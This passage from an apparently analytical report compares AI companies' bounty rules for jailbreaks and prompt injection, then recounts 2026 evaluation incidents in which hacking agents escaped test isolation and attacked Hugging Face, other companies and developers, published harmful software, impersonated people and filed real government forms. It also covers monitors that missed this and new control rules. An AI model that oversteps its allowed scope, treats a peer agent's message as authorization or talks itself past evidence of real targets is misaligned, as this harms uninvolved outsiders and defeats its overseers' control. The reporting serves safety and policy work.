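Anthropic's bounty policy (May 7, 2026 version) covers weaknesses in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact), which people can email to a separate address. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on October 20, 2026, doesn't normally pay for problems with the content of Copilot's answers either. Testers can report these problems on the website used for security bugs by selecting "AI derived harm".

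Google opened a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. It excluded jailbreaks and prompt injections, though Google encouraged people to report them anyway, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google does pay, however, if a prompt injection makes its AI take a harmful action or leak a user's data, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that compares the companies' bounties. A calendar invitation that takes over the recipient's assistant would qualify. Microsoft similarly excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker.

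The pharmacist would have the best chance of a reward under the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced on March 25. It pays for reports of some flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities, mainly harmful actions by AI agents. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete, practical remedy. She could explain the harm, but would find it much harder to identify a remedy without seeing how the product works.

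A tester would also have to find out whose chatbot she was testing. The early 2025 version of Google's general bounty rules doesn't authorize tests of applications built by its cloud customers, but those customers can authorize tests themselves. If a pharmacy runs the chatbot on Google's cloud, she needs the pharmacy's permission. Microsoft's undated rules for security testing, which apply to customers and their consultants as well as to bounty hunters, also limit tests to systems that the tester owns or has explicit permission to test.

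### Open bounties, private bounties and selected testers

Almost anyone can enter an open bounty. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* (terms dated November 20, 2026) admit people as young as 14 if a parent agrees. Testers sign nothing in advance and accept the terms by submitting a vulnerability. The company pays only for results, regardless of how long a tester works.

AI flaws have so far accounted for a small share of bug bounty payments. By October 2025 Google had paid over $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. In 2025 alone it paid more than $17 million across all its bounties, to over 700 researchers, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The Effective Altruism Forum post found that OpenAI had rewarded only six reports under its safety bounty, with a recent average payout of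 $250, the minimum. The likeliest reason, according to the post, is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But too few people may know about the program, or OpenAI may be defining a valid flaw too narrowly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts and rejects.

Private bounties pay for some of the jailbreaks that the open ones exclude. They usually reward a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a set of dangerous questions. In April 2026, OpenAI invited applications for a bounty on biological misuse of GPT-5.5, offering $25,000 to the first person whose prompt got past the safeguards on all five test questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and sign a nondisclosure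 agreement if accepted.

Anthropic has run similar programs since August 2024, when it offered up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The top reward rose to $25,000 in May 2025 and later to $35,000, according to the forum post. The post also says that participants in the current program need relevant experience and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* also invited anyone who came across a universal jailbreak for biological threats on social media or a public forum to report it, but didn't explicitly offer money for these reports.

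The third channel consists of selected tester networks and researcher access programs, in which the company starts by choosing people rather than paying for finished reports. Network members test when the company asks them to, while researchers with special access usually run studies they designed themselves. Microsoft has combined selection with rewards by offering its Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty to participants in Zero Day Quest, a live hacking event.

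These channels suit different people. A biosecurity specialist could reasonably apply for a private bounty, and a university group that wants to measure bias over six months needs an access program. The pharmacist has no relevant testing experience to list on an application, so the open channel is her only realistic option, and it excludes most of what she is likely to find.

### The rules side by side

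OpenAI's rules are spread over several documents. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated on November 20, 2025, is short and leaves the details to the rules of the company's bounty program.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of the rules | Disclosure policy November 2025, safety bounty March 2026, biology bounty July 2026 | May 2026 | General rules early 2025, AI bounty October 2025 | Copilot bounty October 2026, bounty terms November 2026, testing rules undated |
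| Jailbreaks and harmful answers | Outside the public bounty, with private bounties for some | Outside the public bounty, with a private bounty for some | No reward, but reports welcome | No reward, but reports welcome |
| AI flaws in the public bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets | Only flaws in infrastructure and code | Harmful actions, data leaks, theft of a model | Flaws that affect the security of other users |
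| Forbidden acts | Breaking the terms of outside tools while testing connections to them | Harming systems or users, keeping data, attacking other people's accounts, deceiving staff | Touching other people's accounts or data, disrupting services, phishing staff | Accessing other people's data, overloading services, phishing, going beyond a first proof |
| Promise not to sue | Not in the announcements | Yes, for vulnerability research that follows the policy | Not in the general rules | Yes, for research that follows the bounty terms |
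| Secrecy | Full nondisclosure agreement for the biology bounty | Until Anthropic confirms in writing | "Reasonable advance notice" | Until the repair, plus 30 days for details |
| Rewards for AI flaws | Up to $50,000, in the biology bounty | Up to $35,000, in the private bounty | Up to $30,000 | $100 to $30,000 for Copilot |
| Accounts used for testing | No promise in the announcements | No promise | May stay disabled | May be suspended if the tester breaks the rules |

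Microsoft gives the firmest legal promise of the four. It treats research that follows its bounty terms as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also waives any claim under copyright law's anti-hacking rule and, like HackerOne's model statement, any conflicting terms of use. If a report affects another company, Microsoft won't pass it on, even anonymously, until that company promises in writing not to take legal action. But Microsoft can't authorize tests of anyone else's systems, and it alone decides whether a tester who broke the rules did so in good faith.

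Microsoft's promise not to sue probably covers a person who jailbreaks Copilot in their own account. Its testing rules encourage testers to try bypassing the restrictions in a system prompt, so the tester has permission even though the bounty pays nothing for most of the results. Anthropic's position is less clear, because it invites people to email it jailbreaks, but its promise not to sue covers research into "vulnerabilities", and the same policy excludes jailbreaks from the program. A lawyer could argue that the invitation implies protection, but Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the policy.

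Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI protected some academic safety research in early 2024. OpenAI did not repeat that promise in its 2026 announcements, so testers should check the detailed program rules for it before they start.

The companies also respond differently to attempts to extract hidden instructions and other proprietary information. OpenEvidence sued over attempts to extract its system prompt. Microsoft normally pays nothing for a leak of Copilot's system prompt, which suggests that it doesn't consider such leaks serious. OpenAI, however, rewards outputs that expose proprietary information about its models' reasoning.

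### How many attempts prove a flaw

Anthropic asks testers to avoid exploiting a vulnerability "beyond what is minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. Microsoft prohibits any further use of a flaw after an initial proof of concept. These clauses work well for ordinary software. A tester who can open other customers' files by changing a number in a web address needs to do it only once to prove the flaw, preferably with a file from a second account of their own.

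Companies' rules for outside testers are harder to apply to a flaw that appears only in some runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user's permission before it runs certain commands, and Anthropic accepts reports of ways around that safeguard. Suppose a tester finds hidden text that defeats the safeguard in one run out of ten. One success proves that the flaw exists, but Anthropic also requires reproducible steps. If its engineers try the text five times, there is a 59% chance that it will fail every time. The tester therefore has to run the attack many times to estimate how often it works and tell the engineers how many attempts to make.

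OpenAI's safety bounty requires even more repetition, because an attack that uses hidden text to hijack an agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. A tester who succeeds five times out of five can be fairly confident that the attack meets this threshold, since one that works exactly half the time would succeed all five times only about 3% of the time. If the attack works 60% of the time, the tester needs roughly 80 attempts to show that it works more than half the time.

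The Effective Altruism Forum post calls the 50% requirement far too high, because a flaw can do great damage even if it works only once. The objection is a good one when an attacker can easily try many targets. If someone emails hidden text to 1,000 people whose assistants read their mail, and it works on 2% of them, 20 people lose their data. OpenAI presumably wants its engineers to be able to reproduce a flaw and check that they have fixed it. It could get the same benefit by asking for a failure rate and the number of attempts behind it, as the reporting form designed by Longpre and others does. According to the post, the program's detailed rules accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke, so OpenAI may be more flexible than its announcement suggests.

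A tester can satisfy both demands by limiting the harm from each attempt instead of the number of attempts. In the same clause, Anthropic also warns against accessing or using data that the vulnerability exposes. A tester can run an attack 80 times on their own accounts with invented records without exposing anyone's data. If a real person's record appears, Microsoft's rules require the tester to stop immediately, notify the company and delete the data. This is a sound reason to stop, even on the second attempt. The tester also has to pace the attempts, since Anthropic rules out tools that generate heavy traffic.

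Testers sometimes go too far because they want to prove that a flaw is serious and earn a larger reward. Google removes much of that temptation by telling testers, in its general rules, to report a potential security issue as soon as they discover it. Its reward panel then works out the worst that could have happened. Google learns how bad a flaw could be, but not how often it occurs, so this approach only partly solves the problem for AI.

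### Permission to publish

Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it tells them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to anyone until they have "written confirmation from us". It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to make its best efforts to finish investigating promptly, but the clause requiring confirmation sets no deadline for it. The clause also doesn't specify whether Anthropic would be confirming that the flaw is fixed or that the researcher may publish.

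The policy has a useful exception for flaws that several companies share. Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other organizations' products. If a tester finds that the same hidden text works on Google's assistant, they can tell Google right away, but they apparently can't say that Anthropic has the flaw too. This is a reasonable compromise, though it makes the tester repeat the test on every product.

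Microsoft's terms are stricter. A researcher can't discuss a bounty submission with third parties or submit it to a conference until Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and must withhold details that would help attackers for another 30 days. Anyone who sets Microsoft a deadline for the repair becomes ineligible for the reward. A researcher who breaks the secrecy rules may have to repay the reward and may be excluded from the program.

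The rule on deadlines matters because a deadline is the main pressure an outsider can put on a slow company. Microsoft lets researchers opt out of the bounty, and an academic who cares more about a publication date than a reward might do so. But the promise not to sue is part of the same bounty terms, so an academic who opts out might also lose that protection. Withholding only the money would be fairer.

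Waiting for a repair is especially awkward with prompt injection, which may never be completely fixed. Under Microsoft's terms, the company announces when a flaw is fixed, so it could declare a repair after blocking only the wording a tester reported, or keep the case open indefinitely. A fixed limit on the wait, like the 30 business days in the EU's code of practice, would avoid disputes over whether a flaw has been fixed.

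Some testers wait less than the 90 days common for ordinary software before they publish a flaw. Mindgard, a security firm, found that it could get ChatGPT to produce sexualized images of real people. It reported the flaw to OpenAI on January 28, 2026, and published 22 days later, on February 19, according to the timeline in its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). Publishing early warns people whose photographs could be misused, but it also alerts abusers to the flaw.

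Private bounties leave testers much less choice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the nondisclosure agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Keeping the prompts secret is clearly justified, since a working jailbreak could help somebody make a weapon. The ban on sharing findings and communications is harder to defend. It presumably keeps a tester from revealing, for example, that the safeguards failed within two hours or that OpenAI took four months to respond. Those facts would help the public judge whether the safeguards work without helping an attacker much.

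### Suspended accounts

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI deactivated the account of a security researcher known as @log4j for "cyber abuse", according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听*, 2026). He had been using OpenAI's service to study the software in his own Samsung television, and he lost about $500 in credit. He insisted he had never used it to find malicious vulnerabilities or build hacking tools.

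Three days later an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the boundary was hard to draw. He added that OpenAI had never banned this kind of analysis on Codex, its coding system, and was fixing the problem. By November 3 the company had restored the account and apologized by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, without mentioning any change of policy.

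This researcher was using a model as a tool, not testing its safeguards, so the case is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI treats red teams. Still, an automated filter is probably more likely to flag someone who repeatedly asks for forbidden answers than someone taking apart a television. The researcher was also well known, and his complaint caused an outcry among programmers, so a lesser-known researcher might have waited longer than 11 days.

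Other security researchers are avoiding the risk altogether. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that some were leaving locked-down American models for open ones, including Chinese models, that they could run on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues noticed a similar preference for downloadable models in 2024.

Some companies ask testers to identify themselves. Anthropic requires them to register with an email address from HackerOne, which hosts its bounty, and to include their HackerOne username in the requests they send. Microsoft asks Copilot testers to include the letters "MSOBB" in their account names where possible. These labels, which resemble the advance registration that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, should help staff distinguish testers from criminals. But neither company promises to spare labeled accounts from penalties, and a criminal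 could easily add the same letters.

Google recommends creating a separate account for testing, because it can't guarantee that it will restore an account it disables over the tests. This is particularly important for deployers. If a clinic's technician attacks a model through the account that runs the patients' assistant, a suspension could take the assistant offline.

A suspended tester may also be tempted to open a second account. OpenAI's safety bounty rewards people who find ways to evade its account bans, so opening one could count as either a finding or a violation. Anyone who wants to test ban evasion should say so in writing before they are banned for another reason.

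### Control and independence

The companies have decent reasons for controlling these programs. According to the forum post, OpenAI excludes disallowed content from its safety bounty because the problem is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Google also doubts that a reward program is the right way to deal with such issues. Anyone can get a rude answer from a model in a few minutes, and a company that paid for each one would soon have too many reports to handle. Poor reports are already a nuisance in ordinary security work. Anthropic may reject reports from scanners or AI systems that describe false or theoretical flaws, and Microsoft can remove people who send in large numbers of unchecked reports. Delaying publication also gives customers time to install a fix.

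Researchers object that the company under test makes nearly all the decisions. It decides what counts as a flaw, who may join the private programs, whether a tester acted in good faith and how much to pay. Microsoft allows one review of a disputed decision, but its own security center conducts it and the answer is final. A researcher who wants another invitation also has a reason to keep criticism mild. Outsiders therefore have to trust the companies to be fair, though none of this shows that they reject valid reports unfairly.

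Companies could earn some of that trust with little effort by publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, as the forum post suggests, without any detail that an attacker could use. They could also stop applying rules designed for dangerous secrets to flaws that involve no secret. A universal jailbreak for biological questions should stay confidential for as long as it works. But when a chatbot leaves out an overdose warning, patients who know about the problem can check the dose elsewhere, and an attacker learns almost nothing useful. The company can fairly ask the pharmacist to stay silent for a few days while it corrects the answer, but not for months.

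## The 2026 tests in which AI agents attacked outsiders

Anthropic and Google tell outside testers to leave other people's accounts alone. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, attacked uninvolved organizations and people. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its case on July 21, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, and AISI published its *Incident Report* on August 4.

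All three organizations were measuring how well models can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, an agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The testers had turned off some or all of the safeguards that come with a released model, such as filters that block hacking requests, because those filters would hide what the model can do.

The results are therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary chatbot behaves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's usual ChatGPT setup and instructions can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test. But a security firm hired to attack a hospital's assistant may well use an agent with reduced safeguards to do it. If that agent strays onto a neighboring laboratory's server, the firm has the same problem these three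 organizations had.

### What the agents did

OpenAI gave each agent a task from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by outside researchers, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack.

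The attack did not even help the agents cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they attacked because they wrongly assumed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI initially reported that the agents attacked to get the test solutions, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after reading about OpenAI's case, and found six in which its model Claude had broken into real systems. Four involved the same company, which shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise. The model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials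 to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The July count was too low. In August, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed while it was gathering records for outside reviewers. One of those runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, three months before the earliest case it had disclosed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The total is now seven runs in four incidents.

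At AISI, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its research. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, but it concedes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

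Agents misbehaved in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and in 10 of AISI's 122, or about one in 12. AISI's figure comes from a single hard challenge with the internet open, while Anthropic's covers many kinds of exercise, so the roughly 2,000-fold difference doesn't mean AISI's testing was worse. The rate at AISI also varied by model. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. AISI's runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used.

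| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions on scope | Attack a specified practice target | No list of permitted targets, and a false statement that there was no internet access | Nothing specific against misusing the internet or deceiving people |
| Monitoring | Security alerts, but no monitor reading the agents' reasoning | Mostly automated checks of a sample of records afterwards | General security monitoring, with none built for the test |
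| Attacks on outsiders | July 9 to 13 | January for the earliest, April or later for the other three | July 25 to 28 |
| Discovery | July 19, with the link to Hugging Face found on July 20 | July 24 for three incidents, August for the fourth | July 28 |
| First notice to those affected | July 20 | July 27 for the first three incidents | Before August 4 |
| Publication | July 21 | July 30 for three incidents, September for the fourth | August 4 |

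### Nobody had asked the outsiders

The testers in Iowa had permission from one public body but not from another. Hugging Face and the companies that Claude attacked had given no permission. OpenAI could authorize an attack on its own practice machines, but it could not have authorized one on somebody else's servers, however it worded its instructions.

Some of OpenAI's agents noted this in their reasoning. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused over running code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated that message as authorization, although the other agent had no right to give it. Other agents refused to take part. Because the agents' judgment varied so much, anyone who runs several agents in a test should specify that only a named person can widen the scope, and should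 enforce this with controls outside the agents.

A later case led to a proposal on consent. In October 2026, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that didn't exist, tried to break in and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the live one.

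Epoch proposed three minimum standards for such tests: informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test and full reporting afterwards. Testers can ask for consent when they know whose site an agent will visit, but they can't ask everyone on the internet. An agent should therefore be able to reach only the addresses that its task requires and whose owners permit that use.

### An open connection that nobody knew about

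Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, misunderstood each other about the network. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, and neither company knew this was false. Someone could have discovered the mistake by trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before each exercise. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of the connections would have helped.

That check would not have helped at AISI, where everyone who set up the test knew the agents had internet access. The agents needed it to download tools, and AISI also wanted to give them the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models but did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. An organization in this position needs to set a date or an event, such as the arrival of a new model, when it must reassess the risk.

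AISI's choice was worse in one respect, because it deliberately gave agents a way to reach outsiders without telling the agents to leave them alone. But its security team noticed odd outgoing traffic within three days of the first bad run. Anthropic's testers relied on a barrier that didn't exist and took months to find out. OpenAI's barrier existed, but the agents got past it using previously unknown software flaws, so a configuration check alone would probably not have prevented that incident.

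### Telling an agent where to stop

Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access but did not forbid it to use the internet. This false description of the test gave Claude a reason to treat the real systems it encountered as part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the harmful software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was in 2026.

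Anthropic later re-ran its models from points in the original records and changed what they could see. Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognized that its target was a real company, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5, which was harder to deter, acknowledged more risk as the evidence of a real network became clearer but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Written limits take little effort to write and evidently help with some models, but they are too weak to be the only protection.

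An agent also needs an acceptable way to stop when it can't complete its task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some of AISI's prompts contained errors that led the agent to conclude it couldn't win without leaving the intended scope. In Anthropic's January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A human tester who can't get in calls the client, but these agents had a goal, many hours to pursue it and, in at least the Anthropic incident, no working way to quit.

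Impossible tasks explain only part of this behavior. AISI saw similar behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

### Alarms that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier. In late May, during training, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a shared service to pass messages and probe the network. The on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, agents overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, blocked the known weaknesses, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

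Those responders evidently lacked a stop condition. Testers can specify in advance that a run stops if supposedly isolated agents communicate with one another, so nobody has to decide at the time how serious the event is. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The rule would have ended the June run only if somebody had rated that alert among the most severe.

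OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a person reading along would have had plenty of time to intervene.

Reading an agent's reasoning isn't always enough. When Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors on the old records, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behavior. A monitor should be given the scope of the test and should check where the traffic is going, whatever the agent writes about it.

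### Telling the victims

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, after an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and realized that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

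Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday, July 24, and contacted the affected organizations on Monday. The two it could reach that day had not noticed anything. Three days is quick for corporate disclosure, but it means a company could go that long without knowing that someone else's records contained its credentials. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it and published a week later. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, the code-sharing platform its agents had used. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and tell the users the agents had contacted.

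Anthropic took three days to give notice of the incidents but far longer to detect them. The April incident went unnoticed for about three months, and the January one until August. A contract that requires notice within 24 hours of discovery does little if discovery takes six months, so it should also require someone to examine the records within a fixed time after each run.

Notification became slower in some later cases. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologized and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. After Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, Google took nearly two months to tell the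 public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

AI agents can harm outsiders without hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. A hospital assistant that switched from a practice booking page to the real one would cause similar harm. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October.

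### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. It argued that Claude had been misinformed about the network and had arguably been reasonable to treat what it found as simulated. Anthropic was also reassured that its unreleased model had stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

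By September, Anthropic had largely abandoned that account. It now blames two faults in the models as well as the open connection. The models were reckless, and their reasoning was biased in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. Anthropic also regrets using what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed. The unreleased model may have stopped by luck, since it usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same record.

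Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. That is an improvement, though the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

OpenAI found similar faults in its agents. Training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating, they rarely gave up, and they adopted goals from one another. AISI is more cautious and reports mixed evidence on whether its agents treated their targets as real.

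Anthropic attributes its mistaken first analysis partly to its wish to disclose quickly. It was still right to publish in July, but its post would have been more accurate if it had covered only what happened, to whom and when. A company can report those facts within days and explain the causes later.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) contains the most detailed new rules. Anthropic follows them and has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to them. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They first have the model try to escape under close supervision and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. They also confirm that the task is solvable. The prompt lists permitted targets and actions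 and states limits as instructions. During the run, a monitor given the test's scope watches the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the agent goes out of scope.

These rules address nearly everything that went wrong on Anthropic's side, and most would need little change to suit a test of a live product. They don't set a deadline for notifying an outsider harmed by the agent, which is surprising after the events of that summer.

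AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It will also require testers to justify internet access each time. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is building more isolated test environments. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

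### How independent the reviews were

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work at its offices for six days. They received about 1,300 agent records. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. Their 91-page analysis and OpenAI's own 37-page report came out on the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI chose the dates the reviewers could examine, June 26 to July 13. The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though METR reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. To their credit, the reviewers disclose that they weighed the risk that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting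 investigators in future. A reviewer with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider that risk.

The review is strong evidence about what the agents did but much less useful for judging the people in charge. Anyone writing test rules may learn the most from why staff let the June run continue. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* similarly argues that voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

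The written terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR are broader. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. AISI also planned a METR review but was still deciding its scope when it published.

Congress has had less success getting information. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained to Anthropic on September 2 that it had withheld its logs and failed to fully answer most of his questions. He also argued that nothing in its reply indicated that its own systems would have caught the incidents. This is hard to dispute, because Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. He wanted to know how Anthropic decides when to escalate an incident and whom to notify, and whether the three known incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth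 a week later.

### Whether anyone had to report

A human who did what these agents did would risk prosecution. But the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, and the testers had not intended any agent to enter Hugging Face. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when agents break out and hack, because there is no clearly identifiable responsible party. That goes a little far, because if a court treats an agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the company running it is an obvious candidate for the responsible party, though intent would be difficult to prove. Intent would be easier to argue if the company kept running a test after learning that its agents were attacking outsiders.

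Fischer and Presta also found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such events. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Similar laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect at the start of 2027, allow 72 hours. All three laws define a critical incident so narrowly that no breakout has clearly qualified. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not qualify.

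The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The act's definition covers harms such as death, disrupted infrastructure and serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding.

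Australia may go further. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that on November 10 the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. One is to consider making it compulsory to report agents' misaligned behavior and hacking within a set time. The government is also weighing a "failure to prevent" offense, which could avoid the problem of intent because prosecutors would ask whether the company took adequate precautions instead of having to show that it wanted the break-in.

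A U.S. House bill introduced on June 25, before any of the three disclosures, would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Reporting that a model can hack is different from reporting an attack it has carried out. In October, a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defense official in charge of designing the process.

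The same month, NIST and two security agencies published a set of voluntary practices, the federal measure that best fits accidents during tests. Hoefer explains that the practices cover both training and evaluation. The agencies define a control incident as an agent doing something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby breaching its operator's limits, even if nobody outside is affected. They also include near-misses, and ask developers to preserve evidence and strengthen controls before restarting. OpenAI's June alert, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would probably have qualified.

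One weakness of the definition is that it depends on the operator having set limits. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone, so it is debatable whether the agents compromised any limit by writing to strangers. A careless tester who sets few limits could therefore have less to report than a careful one. Harm to an outsider who never agreed to the test should count as an incident regardless of what the instructions said.

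The practices also exclude events caused mainly by an adversary, such as a prompt injection. If a red team plants hidden text in a hospital's records and the assistant emails a real patient's file to a stranger, that would probably count as an ordinary security incident, even though the patient needs to be told just as quickly as if the practices covered it.

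## Disclosing flaws in medical devices: the St. Jude pacemaker dispute

In 2016 MedSec, a security start-up in Miami, found flaws in St. Jude Medical's implanted heart devices and took them to an investment firm, Muddy Waters, instead of the manufacturer. MedSec had spent more than a year examining devices from four leading companies and thought St. Jude's were the worst. Muddy Waters was known for short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Under their arrangement, MedSec would earn more the further St. Jude's share price fell.

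### The report and the lawsuit

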